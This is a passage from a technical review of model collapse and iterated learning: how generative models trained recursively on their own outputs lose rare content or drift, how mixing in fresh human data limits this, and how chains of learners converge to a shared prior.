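Smoothing can also push the chain in a particular direction. One method adds one imaginary answer of each kind before calculating the proportions. If K of 100 answers express an attitude, the next model's share is (K + 1)/102. This is the equation from the previous section with s = 0.98 and a resting point of 50%. An attitude expressed in 10% of answers at the start would average about 35% after 50 generations, although nothing in the original data supported the increase.

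Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, shows that smoothing can make variance grow over generations instead of shrink. In this simulation, each generation puts a small bell curve around every data point and draws the next sample from their sum. Chains that started with several separate clusters merged them into a single hump within 30 generations. In a chain that started from one bell curve, the variance grew because each round of smoothing added spread. These chains still lost information about the original distribution, by filling the gaps between clusters with outputs that were originally rare or absent.

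*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, a 2022 paper, trained neural language models on artificial languages where the true probability of every sentence was known. After a single round of training, the models underestimated the probability of well-formed sentences, especially rare ones, and overestimated that of rare garbled ones. The expected frequency of a rare output therefore falls from one generation to the next, whereas in the Wright–Fisher process it stays constant.

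More training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *GRAFT* (2026) examines a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually refining random noise. The model overused common words and underused rare ones, even though it had trained on five times as many tokens as a GPT-2 model of comparable size. A common quality test can miss this deficit because it scores text with GPT-2, which gives rare words a lower probability.

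In large training sets, small systematic errors like these can matter far more than sampling error. Suppose 10% of answers express some attitude, and each generation trains on a million answers. Sampling error alone would typically move that share by about 0.3 percentage points over 100 generations. If each model also expressed the attitude 1% less often than its training data did, the share would fall to 3.7%. More data would reduce the sampling error but not the systematic loss.

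The settings used to generate outputs can have a similar effect. Suppose a model expresses its attitude by choosing between two one-token answers, and each generation samples at a temperature of 0.9. Each round of sampling then multiplies the log odds by 1/0.9. A 10% answer would fall to about 0.2% in ten generations, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a pretrained image generator on its own images and varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly each image follows its prompt. Low settings made the images blurrier with each generation, while high settings produced exaggerated features and repetitive patterns. The guidance scale mattered more than any of the 11 other factors they tested, including the learning rate and the size of the dataset.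 They model the process as selection that moves the average image in a constant direction while the variance stabilizes, which is directed drift rather than neutral sampling.

Pure sampling theory is still a useful baseline, because departures from it show what the network adds. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found that the theory predicted the survival of rare words in word-counting models to within 3 percentage points. For a small neural model restarted from its pretrained weights, the theory predicted that 33% of rare words would survive ten generations, but 59% did. The pretrained weights probably resupplied words that had disappeared from the training data.

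Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, use measurements from one round of training to predict the loss of rare outputs over several. They calculate the sampling error exactly, measure how a trained generator's output responds to different mixtures of training data, and apply both repeatedly to forecast later rounds. They tested the method on ten types of small generator, in chains that included some fresh real data, by predicting the risk that a rare category would lose its most typical examples within six rounds. For nine types, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth it was 16 points, because that generator's behaviour kept changing as the chain went on. Measurements from one round can therefore be used to predict several more, but only if each new model responds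 to its data in much the same way as the last.

Their image experiments also show how a simple count can miss a loss. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of typical-looking bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. An attitude could change in the same way. The proportion of answers that a judge model labels "honest" might stay constant while borderline examples of honesty replace the clearest ones.

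## Model collapse in language models and what prevents it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic data set as large as the original. Every generation started from the same base model, and the researchers ran the whole chain of generations five times.

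Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28 when later training sets contained none of the original data, but only slightly when every training set included a random 10% of it. Individual outputs could degrade much more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model in generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

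Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early and a late stage of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare outputs found in real data. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety. They prove that late collapse must happen in idealized cases, such as a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples. The language models they tested did not reach late collapse. Later generations wrote more text that the first model considered highly probable, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced.

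The paper names three sources of error: finite samples, models that are too simple for the data, and imperfect training. Only finite samples cause sampling drift, and this experiment can't separate that drift from the effects of the other two. The experiment also used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Like a low temperature, this removes rare wording in every generation. The rise in perplexity is therefore good evidence that this loop does harm, but weak evidence that sampling drift is the cause.

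### Decline in larger models

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pretraining data are public. They ran continual chains, in which the current model generated a billion tokens each round and then continued its pretraining on them. In some chains the model generated text from an empty prompt, and in others it continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a human document.

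After three rounds, all six chains scored lower than the original models on six standard benchmarks. With empty prompts, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and then 58.6, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Perplexity on the original pretraining text also ended higher in every chain, although it briefly improved in one. The models declined slowly rather than breaking down, but a billion tokens is very little compared with the original pretraining.

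A control experiment makes it unlikely that the extra training itself caused the damage. Training on a billion tokens of curated human text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3. The models scored 59.7 and 64.5 after training with the same settings on a billion tokens of their own text.

Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the benchmark scores, so they attributed the decline to the text's quality. They had GPT-4o compare synthetic and original samples and choose the better training material. For the smaller model with empty prompts, GPT-4o chose the synthetic text in 11% of comparisons after one round and 1.4% after three. With 64-token human prompts, the figure after three rounds was 13%. A little human text in the prompt seems to keep the output closer to what people write.

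### Random losses and shared directions

Le used the Wright–Fisher formula from the previous section to forecast the loss of rare words from sampling error alone, which can show how much of a decline is due to chance. The tests used simple models that count three-word sequences, trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations of training only on their own output, the training text contained 20% of its original rare words in the Darwin chains and 18% in the Melville chains, the same percentages the formula predicted. The formula has no adjustable settings and uses only the word counts in the first training text and the size of each sample. In these chains, which rare words disappear is random, but the number of different words falls every time.

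OPT-125m was the neural model in the previous section that kept far more rare words than the formula predicts. In the first round, however, it kept slightly fewer than predicted, 75% instead of 78%. To test whether its pretrained weights were restoring lost words, Le ran new chains on abstracts of research papers written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh human text in each round. Each round started from the pretrained weights in some chains and from the previous round's weights in others.

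The restarted chains levelled off, and in late generations they gave rare words about 1.6 times less probability than a chain trained only on human text did. In the continual chains, the gap was 2.3 times and still growing by about 7% per generation. Restarting each generation from the same model therefore limits drift, even when all the text the new model trains on comes from earlier models. Continual chains lack this limit, so they may also be riskier for preserving a trait.

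Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, found changes in models' writing that sampling error can't explain. Liu put each of five small models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia (2.8 billion), through ten rounds of continual training on 3,000 of its own texts and tracked 17 features of the writing. In GPT-2's output, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more common and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more common. Passive verbs fell by 56%, subjunctives by 53% and question marks by 92%.

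GPT-2 produced about 770,000 tokens per generation, including about 1,200 connectives (roughly 1.6 per thousand tokens). Sampling error would typically change that count by about 3% in one generation and 9% in ten. Connectives cluster within texts, so the true error is larger, but hardly large enough to double their frequency. GPT-2 was also retrained for the same number of rounds on fresh human text, and the features of its output barely changed. Some part of the loop was therefore shifting the text in a particular direction.

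Liu proposes that features which need more grammatical structure decline faster. Across the five models, a feature's structural depth explained about 29% of the variation in its rate of decline, and predicted that rate better than the feature's original frequency did. But the rule is much less reliable for a single chain, since the correlation was only between 0.09 and 0.18 when Liu ran GPT-2 for six generations with three random seeds, which is too weak to be useful.

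Connectives and hedges rose and passives fell in both GPT-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, but some other changes differed between the models. Question marks fell by 92% in GPT-2 and rose by 44% in Pythia, and parentheses fell by 57% in one model and rose more than eightfold in the other. The results also depended on the sampling settings, which in the main experiment excluded unlikely tokens and penalized repetition. When GPT-2 sampled without these restrictions for five generations, surface markers such as connectives fell by about 11% on average, while structures such as passives and questions fell by 27%. The decline of complex grammar therefore looks like the more general tendency, and the rise of connectives may result from the sampling settings.

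Standard measures of complexity would have missed much of this. Sentences in GPT-2's output grew more complex by the usual count of grammatical links, words grew longer, and vocabulary became more varied. A summary score can therefore improve while what it is meant to summarize gets worse.

### Replacing, accumulating and mixing data

The chains that decline fastest throw away old data after each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one set of chains, the new stories replaced the old ones, while in the other they were added to a growing pool that still contained the originals.

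With replacement, the error on held-out original stories rose with every model size and temperature tested. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers ran a control in which the synthetic set grew just as large but contained no older text. Error still rose, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so this experiment tested how well a chain preserves its starting data and not how well it preserves human writing.)

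A bell curve with a known spread shows why accumulation works. Each generation estimates only the centre, m. Let every batch contain M numbers, and let e(n) be the random error in the average of batch n, with variance σ²/M. Under replacement, each estimate is the previous one plus a new error:

m(n) = m(n−1) + e(n)

This is a random walk, and its expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first estimate. Under accumulation, the n − 1 older batches have an average of m(n−1), while the new batch has an average of m(n−1) + e(n). The average of the whole pool is therefore

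m(n) = [(n−1) m(n−1) + m(n−1) + e(n)]/n = m(n−1) + e(n)/n

The error in the nth estimate has a weight of 1/n, so it adds 1/n² as much variance as the error in the first. After n estimates, the expected squared error is the first estimate's expected squared error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however large n gets. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression.

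The next table extends the example to other policies. It gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's error, for large batches of equal size.

| Data policy | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all data with the last model's output | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Replace all data, but let the synthetic set grow as fast as an accumulating pool | 2.9 | 5.2 | no limit |
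| Discard old data, 10% of each new set human | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Keep everything, all new data synthetic | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Keep everything, 10% of new data human | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Keep everything, half of new data human | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |

Accumulating data only shrinks the steps of the random walk, so an early error stays in the chain permanently, whereas fresh human data pulls later models towards the truth. If a model series acquired a mistaken attitude early on, keeping all the data would help later models retain roughly that attitude.

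The bound also assumes that the errors average zero. Suppose each generation pushes the estimate 0.3 units in the same direction. Over 50 generations, the estimate moves about 15 units under replacement but only about 1 under accumulation, where the nth push moves it by 0.3/n. The total drift under accumulation has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that reaching 3 units would take more than 30,000 generations.

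That protection depends on how fast the synthetic text grows. If each generation wrote as much text as the existing pool contained, every new batch would make up half of the enlarged pool, and the estimate would move 0.15 units each generation. Accumulation would then halve the speed of directed drift, but the drift would not slow any further over time.

Real networks don't always follow the simple case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small image generators on photographs of faces. Accumulating data greatly slowed the damage, but error kept rising, and the pictures lost details such as glasses while keeping the main differences between faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), summarizing earlier work, notes that a model trained on an accumulating pool still performs worse than one trained only on real data.

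### How much fresh data is enough

In the bell-curve example, a constant share of human data eventually removes all error. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, asked whether that share could shrink towards zero. Their models estimate both the centre and the spread, keep all past data and don't distinguish real from synthetic samples.

Let r(t) be the real share of the batch added in round t, and w(t) that batch's share of the whole pool. Their product is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly added real data. The estimated distribution converges to the true one exactly when these fractions add up to infinity:

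Σ r(t) w(t) = ∞

With equal batches, w(t) is close to 1/t, and any constant share of real data meets the condition, however small. A share that falls like 1/log t also meets it, and is still about 11% after 10,000 rounds. A share that falls like 1/√t does not meet it, and reaches 1% after 10,000 rounds.

A chain can fail this test without collapsing in the everyday sense. Even if no one adds real data after the first round, Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected squared error of the centre never exceeds twice its initial value. With 100 original data points, the expected variance also stays above 98% of the true value.

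Passing the test can also mean little in practice, because convergence may be extremely slow. If less than half of the new data is synthetic, the squared error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of the new data is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. In experiments with a small image generator, every chain with some fresh real data improved on its first model, but the chains with a large synthetic share eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

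These results depend on the type of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions and with large enough samples, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which a method that works well on real data collapses arbitrarily quickly on synthetic data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) show in *Preventing Model Collapse* that, for chains that mix human and synthetic data, an earlier formula for the minimum human share can become uninformative when the number of possible outputs is very large, as it is in language.

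### Human data in trained models

In the chains that Le trained on Darwin's text, adding a modest amount of fresh human text in each round reduced the loss of rare words. Without fresh text, 20% of the rare words remained after 12 generations, compared with 49% with 10% fresh text and 75% with 30%. The fresh text alone contained only 15% and 40% of the rare words, respectively. The chains kept more because the synthetic text also contained words from earlier fresh samples. Fresh text also helped OPT-125m. Its perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 when it trained only on its own output, but levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh text and 56 with 30%.

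Filtering a model's own output is no substitute if the filter favours text to which the model already assigns high probability. When Le kept the most probable half of OPT-125m's samples in each round, 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% with a random half. Nakamura and colleagues selected text by perplexity for a single round and found no improvement over the original model.

Continual models lose less of what they have learned than restarted models do, but they are slower to drop what is no longer true. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in some city, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived, with 30% fresh text in each round. When nobody moved, continual models named the right city for 65% of people and restarted models for 19%. When 40% of people moved in every generation, continual models gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for restarted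 models.

The kind of human text matters as well as the amount. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each generation, they fine-tuned a small base model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added the model's own texts and some new human ones to the pool. On one Twitter data set, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, and levelled off at half or more. Losses were small on two other data sets, one of tweets by senators and one of Reddit posts.

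To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the data sets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and more variety of meaning. Clusters with better writing tended to lose less of both, and clusters with a wider range of meanings tended to lose less quality. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing one property would change the outcome. In chains that mixed several sources, the text generated for one source depended mostly on the human data from that source. The political lean of the human data also affected which way a bias moved.

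A developer therefore can't determine a safe share of synthetic data from a single experiment. The same share can leave one kind of text almost unchanged and noticeably degrade another, and an average over all kinds of text could hide the difference.

### The dispute over how likely collapse is

Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data and count as collapse any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the outputs, which may lose nearly all variety, lose rare cases, blur or drop whole groups, or include things that never occurred in the real data. The eighth concerns a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

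The same result can therefore count as collapse or not. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the theorem about bell curves in the *Nature* paper combines two separate effects. The spread shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the centre wanders. As the previous section showed, this expected distance is misleading because the centre eventually stops moving in a typical chain. Whether a value will "collapse" likewise depends on whether the word means loss of variety, distance from the original or average behaviour over many chains.

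Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming experiments are unrealistic because nobody deletes the web after training a model, and developers keep collecting more text and filtering it better. Schaeffer and colleagues also knew of no frontier model that had started its pretraining from its predecessor's weights. They therefore expect that training on the web will not cause a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, but that models will lose some rare material, at an unknown rate.

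One of their arguments is that, if sampling error is the only source of error, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

This is a strong argument against total collapse through sampling error, but it puts no limit on directed drift. The OLMo-2 models declined within three rounds, and GPT-2's use of connectives doubled within ten.

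Xie and Hu take the pessimistic view that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each training set contains too little fresh real data. This is compatible with much of what Schaeffer and colleagues say, because the two groups assume different data policies. It is unclear which policy the real world resembles. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of web pages are machine-written or machine-edited, which is well below the 50% at which convergence slows in Turgeman and Tirer's theory. At its recent rate of growth, the share would pass 50% around the end of 2029, although filtering could keep the share in actual training sets lower.

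Some parts of the web could reach that point much earlier. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* cites an argument that collapse may come sooner and be more severe for marginalized communities and languages with little written material, because their text is already rare in the data. This is more plausible given the finding that each source of text changes mostly independently of the others. A model could keep improving on standard English benchmarks while its command of a small language, or of views that few people write down, steadily declined.

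## Iterated learning and convergence to the learner's prior

Restarting every generation from the same pretrained weights limited the loss of rare words in Le's chains. Each model in such a chain combines new data with the same prior expectations. The theory of iterated learning predicts that, under certain conditions, the chain's output will come to reflect those expectations and no longer depend on where the chain started.

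In iterated learning, each learner infers a hypothesis from data that the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. Linguists began simulating this process in the late 1990s to learn how languages acquire their structure. Psychologists have also run it with people. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which a participant saw 20 points scattered around a descending line, then redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine rounds, the points lay along an ascending line. Chains that start from random points end the same way. People seem to expect two quantities to rise together, and this expectation gradually replaced the original pattern.

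Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end if the learners follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After it sees data d, the probability becomes

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

This new probability is the posterior. P(d|h) is the chance that a learner who holds h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, and it doesn't have to be a conscious or innate belief. A hypothesis with a low prior needs more evidence.

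The learner must then choose one hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that it samples from the posterior, so it chooses a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 80% four times out of five.

### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.7. Each learner passes on a single observation, which points to the learner's own hypothesis 90% of the time and to the other one 10% of the time.

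If the observation points to A, the next learner's posterior for A is

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95

If it points to B, the posterior for A is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

A learner who holds A produces an observation that points to A 90% of the time. The next learner therefore chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.88. If the first learner holds B, the next one chooses A with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or about 0.28.

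Suppose there are many such chains, 70% of them at A. In each generation, 12% of the chains at A switch to B, and 28% of the chains at B switch to A. Both groups are 8.4% of all chains, so the share at A stays at 70%, exactly the prior. Individual chains keep switching forever, staying at A for about eight generations on average and at B for between three and four. Over a long run, each chain spends 70% of its time at A.

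The influence of the starting point fades quickly. Whatever one learner holds, the next has at least a 28% chance of choosing A and at least a 12% chance of choosing B. This means there is a 40% chance that a learner's choice doesn't depend on the previous learner, so the influence of the start shrinks to 60% of its size in each generation. After ten generations, a chain that began at A is at A with probability 0.702, and one that began at B is at A with probability 0.696. In the equation for drift and attraction given earlier, s is 0.6 and the resting point is 0.7.

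### Why the prior always wins

The general proof has two steps. The first shows that the prior reproduces itself. Suppose a learner's chance of holding each hypothesis equals its prior probability. Its data then have probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner chooses h is

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first equality is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1.

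The second step shows that chains with other starting points also converge to the prior. If a chain's first hypothesis is drawn from the prior, its probabilities never change. If part of every choice is independent of the previous learner, as in the example, the difference between this chain's probabilities and those of a chain that starts at a fixed hypothesis shrinks by at least a constant factor in each generation. The probabilities of the chain with the fixed start must therefore approach the prior. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts in every generation.

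The amount of data affects how long the chain takes to reach this end state, but not the end state itself. If each learner in the example passed on ten observations instead of one, a learner who followed someone at B would choose A only about 0.15% of the time. The influence of the starting state would then take about 320 generations to halve. After 50 generations, 93% of the chains that began at B would still be at B, so an experimenter could easily conclude that B was stable.

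The theorem applies equally to good and bad starting points. If a developer gave the first model in a chain a carefully chosen attitude and left every later model to learn it from its predecessor's output, the attitude would fade just as a mistake would. This matters for whether a model's values can survive many small steps.

To converge to the prior, though, a chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. If observations in the example always identified the hypothesis that produced them, no chain would leave its starting point. All learners must also have the same prior and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each kind of data.

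Restarted training roughly meets the requirement that all learners share a prior, because every model starts from the same base model. Guo and colleagues restarted their chains partly for this reason, but they describe the match between self-training and iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

In continual training, the learners have no shared prior to pull the chains back. If each Bayesian learner takes its predecessor's posterior as its own prior, its data are generated from the same beliefs it starts with, so on average they leave its belief in A unchanged. That belief follows a random walk until the learners are virtually certain of one hypothesis, much like the earlier chains that ended with models always or never advising resignation. The first learner's belief permanently affects the odds of each outcome. If it gives A a probability of 0.2,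 about 20% of chains end at A and 80% at B.

### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

A learner who wants the best chance of being right would always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, and this greatly affects where the chain ends. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can also be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

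With a prior of 0.7 for A, an observation that points to B still makes B the more probable hypothesis, so each learner adopts whichever hypothesis its single observation points to. Since 10% of observations are misleading in either direction, the chain spends half its time at A. The same happens with any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. But with a prior of 0.95, A still has a posterior of 68% after an observation that points to B, so every learner after the first chooses A.

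A weak prior can also have a large effect, because it breaks ties. Suppose half of all observations fit A and B equally well. After such an observation, the posterior equals the prior, so a learner with a prior of even 0.51 on A chooses A. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the chain then spends 92% of its time on A.

This table shows how much time chains spend at A in the long run:

| Prior for A | Learners sample | Learners choose the most probable | Learners choose the most probable, and half of observations fit both |
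|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) uses this effect to explain why languages are so regular. Its miniature languages had four meanings, each in one of four classes, such as types of verb ending. A language was completely regular if all its meanings shared a class. The prior favoured regularity only slightly, giving the four completely regular languages, out of 256 possible languages, a combined probability of about 2%.

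When learners chose the most probable language, completely regular languages made up about 58% of the long-run total if each learner saw ten examples, and about 84% if each saw only three. A regular pattern can survive if the learner sees one instance of it, but an exception disappears unless the learner sees that exception. Dowman and colleagues conclude that a nearly universal feature of language doesn't require a strong innate bias, since a weak bias and limited data can also produce it.

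Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, similarly concludes from later versions of the model that there has to be some bias towards regularity, but that its strength makes no difference to the languages that emerge. Kirby also describes an experiment in which people copied drawings in a chain. The drawings became simpler when participants had to draw from memory, but not when the previous drawing stayed in view, so the bias could build up only when people had to reconstruct what they had seen.

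Inferring the strength of a base model's bias from the end state of a chain of language models is therefore risky. A chain that always ends with the same opinion may have started from a base model that barely preferred it, so finding only a slight preference in the base model doesn't show that the preference will stay slight.

### Preserving the start with longer training sessions

Under the theorem, the influence of the starting point fades if each generation gets a fixed amount of data, however large. Chazelle and Wang prove that this influence can last forever if the amount of data grows slowly over the generations. For a finite set of hypotheses, the number of observations needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the generation number, t.

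This works because the chance that the data mislead a learner falls exponentially with the number of observations. With a fast enough logarithmic schedule, the chance of a switch in generation t falls like 1/t². These chances have a finite sum, and a few extra observations in every generation can make that sum as small as desired.

In the two-hypothesis example, assume again that learners sample and that the prior for A is 0.7. Chazelle and Wang's bound implies that a chain has at least a 95% chance of staying at B forever if the number of observations grows logarithmically, from 7 for the first learner to 25 for the hundredth and 61 for the millionth. If every learner got ten observations instead, the chain would eventually spend 70% of its time at A.

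The earlier bell-curve example required much faster growth because its estimates could be slightly wrong and these errors built up. With only two hypotheses, a learner either recovers the original exactly or switches to the other. Chazelle and Wang find that their method needs roughly linear growth when the hypotheses form a continuous range. If learners choose their teachers at random instead of always learning from the latest one, roughly logarithmic growth is enough even for a continuous range.

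### Using chains to find a language model's prior

If a chain of learners ends at their prior, running the chain is a way to discover it. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, tried this with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides. They repeatedly blanked out a random word in a sentence and replaced it with one sampled from BERT's probabilities. They ran ten chains from each of 20 Wikipedia sentences, half of which BERT assigned high probability and half low. The difference between the two groups soon began to disappear.

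They then compared 5,000 sentences from such chains with BERT's training text. Word frequency ranks in the two collections correlated at 0.75, though the chains produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. BERT's prior over sentences is therefore largely what it learned in training. A chain of trained models that converges to its prior may be returning to the patterns in its pretraining data, which can be varied.

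Some chains got stuck, in some cases repeating the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", for example, any two of the words made the third almost certain, so replacing one word at a time rarely broke up the phrase. Yamakoshi and colleagues solved this by adding a 0.1% chance in each round of blanking out the entire sentence and starting again. A single restart is enough to erase the original sentence, but most recursive loops have no comparable step. Without restarts, a chain may keep traces of its original sentence for far longer than anyone observes it.

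Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. To find its prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a random age between 1 and the prediction, presented it as the age of another man, and repeated the question. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds in each experiment. The model's weights never changed, so only a number passed from one round to the next.

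The resulting priors looked similar to those from experiments with people, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye, using published graphs. They also tested the priors for cause and effect by predicting GPT-4's answers to further questions from them. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a prior that treated all possibilities as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the typical error was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the equal-likelihood prior. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that the chains had found GPT-4's real prior.

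In their coin experiment, GPT-4 received the outcomes of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The predicted share then became the probability of heads for the next ten simulated flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, consistent with a prior in which almost every coin lands the same way each time.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation of the U-shaped result. A model might just repeat the proportion it was shown, so that 3 heads in 10 flips leads to a prediction of 30 in 100. The chain is then a Wright–Fisher process with a sample size of ten, which always ends at all heads or all tails. The U shape would come from sampling drift and would not be evidence about the model's prior for coins.

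To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu varied the number of heads at the start. A chain that samples from a posterior should eventually stop depending on this number, whereas a chain that repeats proportions should end at all heads more often if it starts with more heads. GPT-4o-mini fitted the second pattern closely, even at a sampling temperature of 1, where its choices were still almost deterministic. The predictions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped depending on the starting number, but they centred on 50% heads, with no peaks at the extremes. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so their findings cast doubt on the earlier result but don't refute it. In the lifespan experiment, the predictions of all the models they tested stopped depending on the starting value.

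A chain that forgets its starting point has not necessarily reached the prior. GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every starting point because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could move away from all tails but not from all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this result to the repeated procedure, not to a belief in biased coins. In the two-hypothesis example, if learners choose the most probable hypothesis and the prior probability of A is 0.7, the chain also forgets its start but spends 50% of its time at A, rather than the 70% that would match the prior.

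### Does repeated learning amplify bias?

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to language models that learn from each other's outputs. They assume that each model acts on the most probable hypothesis. Their main proposition is that, after enough generations, the models become certain of a single hypothesis at a peak of their shared prior. If a filter removes data from unsuitable hypotheses, the models end at a peak among the remaining hypotheses.

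This can't be true of every such chain. In the two-hypothesis example, with a prior of 0.7 and one noisy observation per generation, learners who choose the most probable hypothesis switch between A and B forever. Ren and colleagues base their proof on a parallel with expectation-maximization, a statistical method that averages over all possible data at each step. Griffiths and Kalish had shown that the chain corresponds exactly to a version of the method that uses one random sample per step, and its results keep varying around the peak. So amplification is common, but its strength depends on the noise and the amount of data.

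Ren and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B. A model saw a few examples of which objects turned on a light, wrote down a rule and used it to produce examples for the next model. Ren and colleagues report that the results supported the theory. The models learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when models are trained on each other's outputs in a chain.

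Guo and colleagues' self-training experiments changed the model weights. Grammatical consistency rose and then fell in their chains, which steady amplification can't explain. They attribute the fall to a lack of any pressure to communicate.

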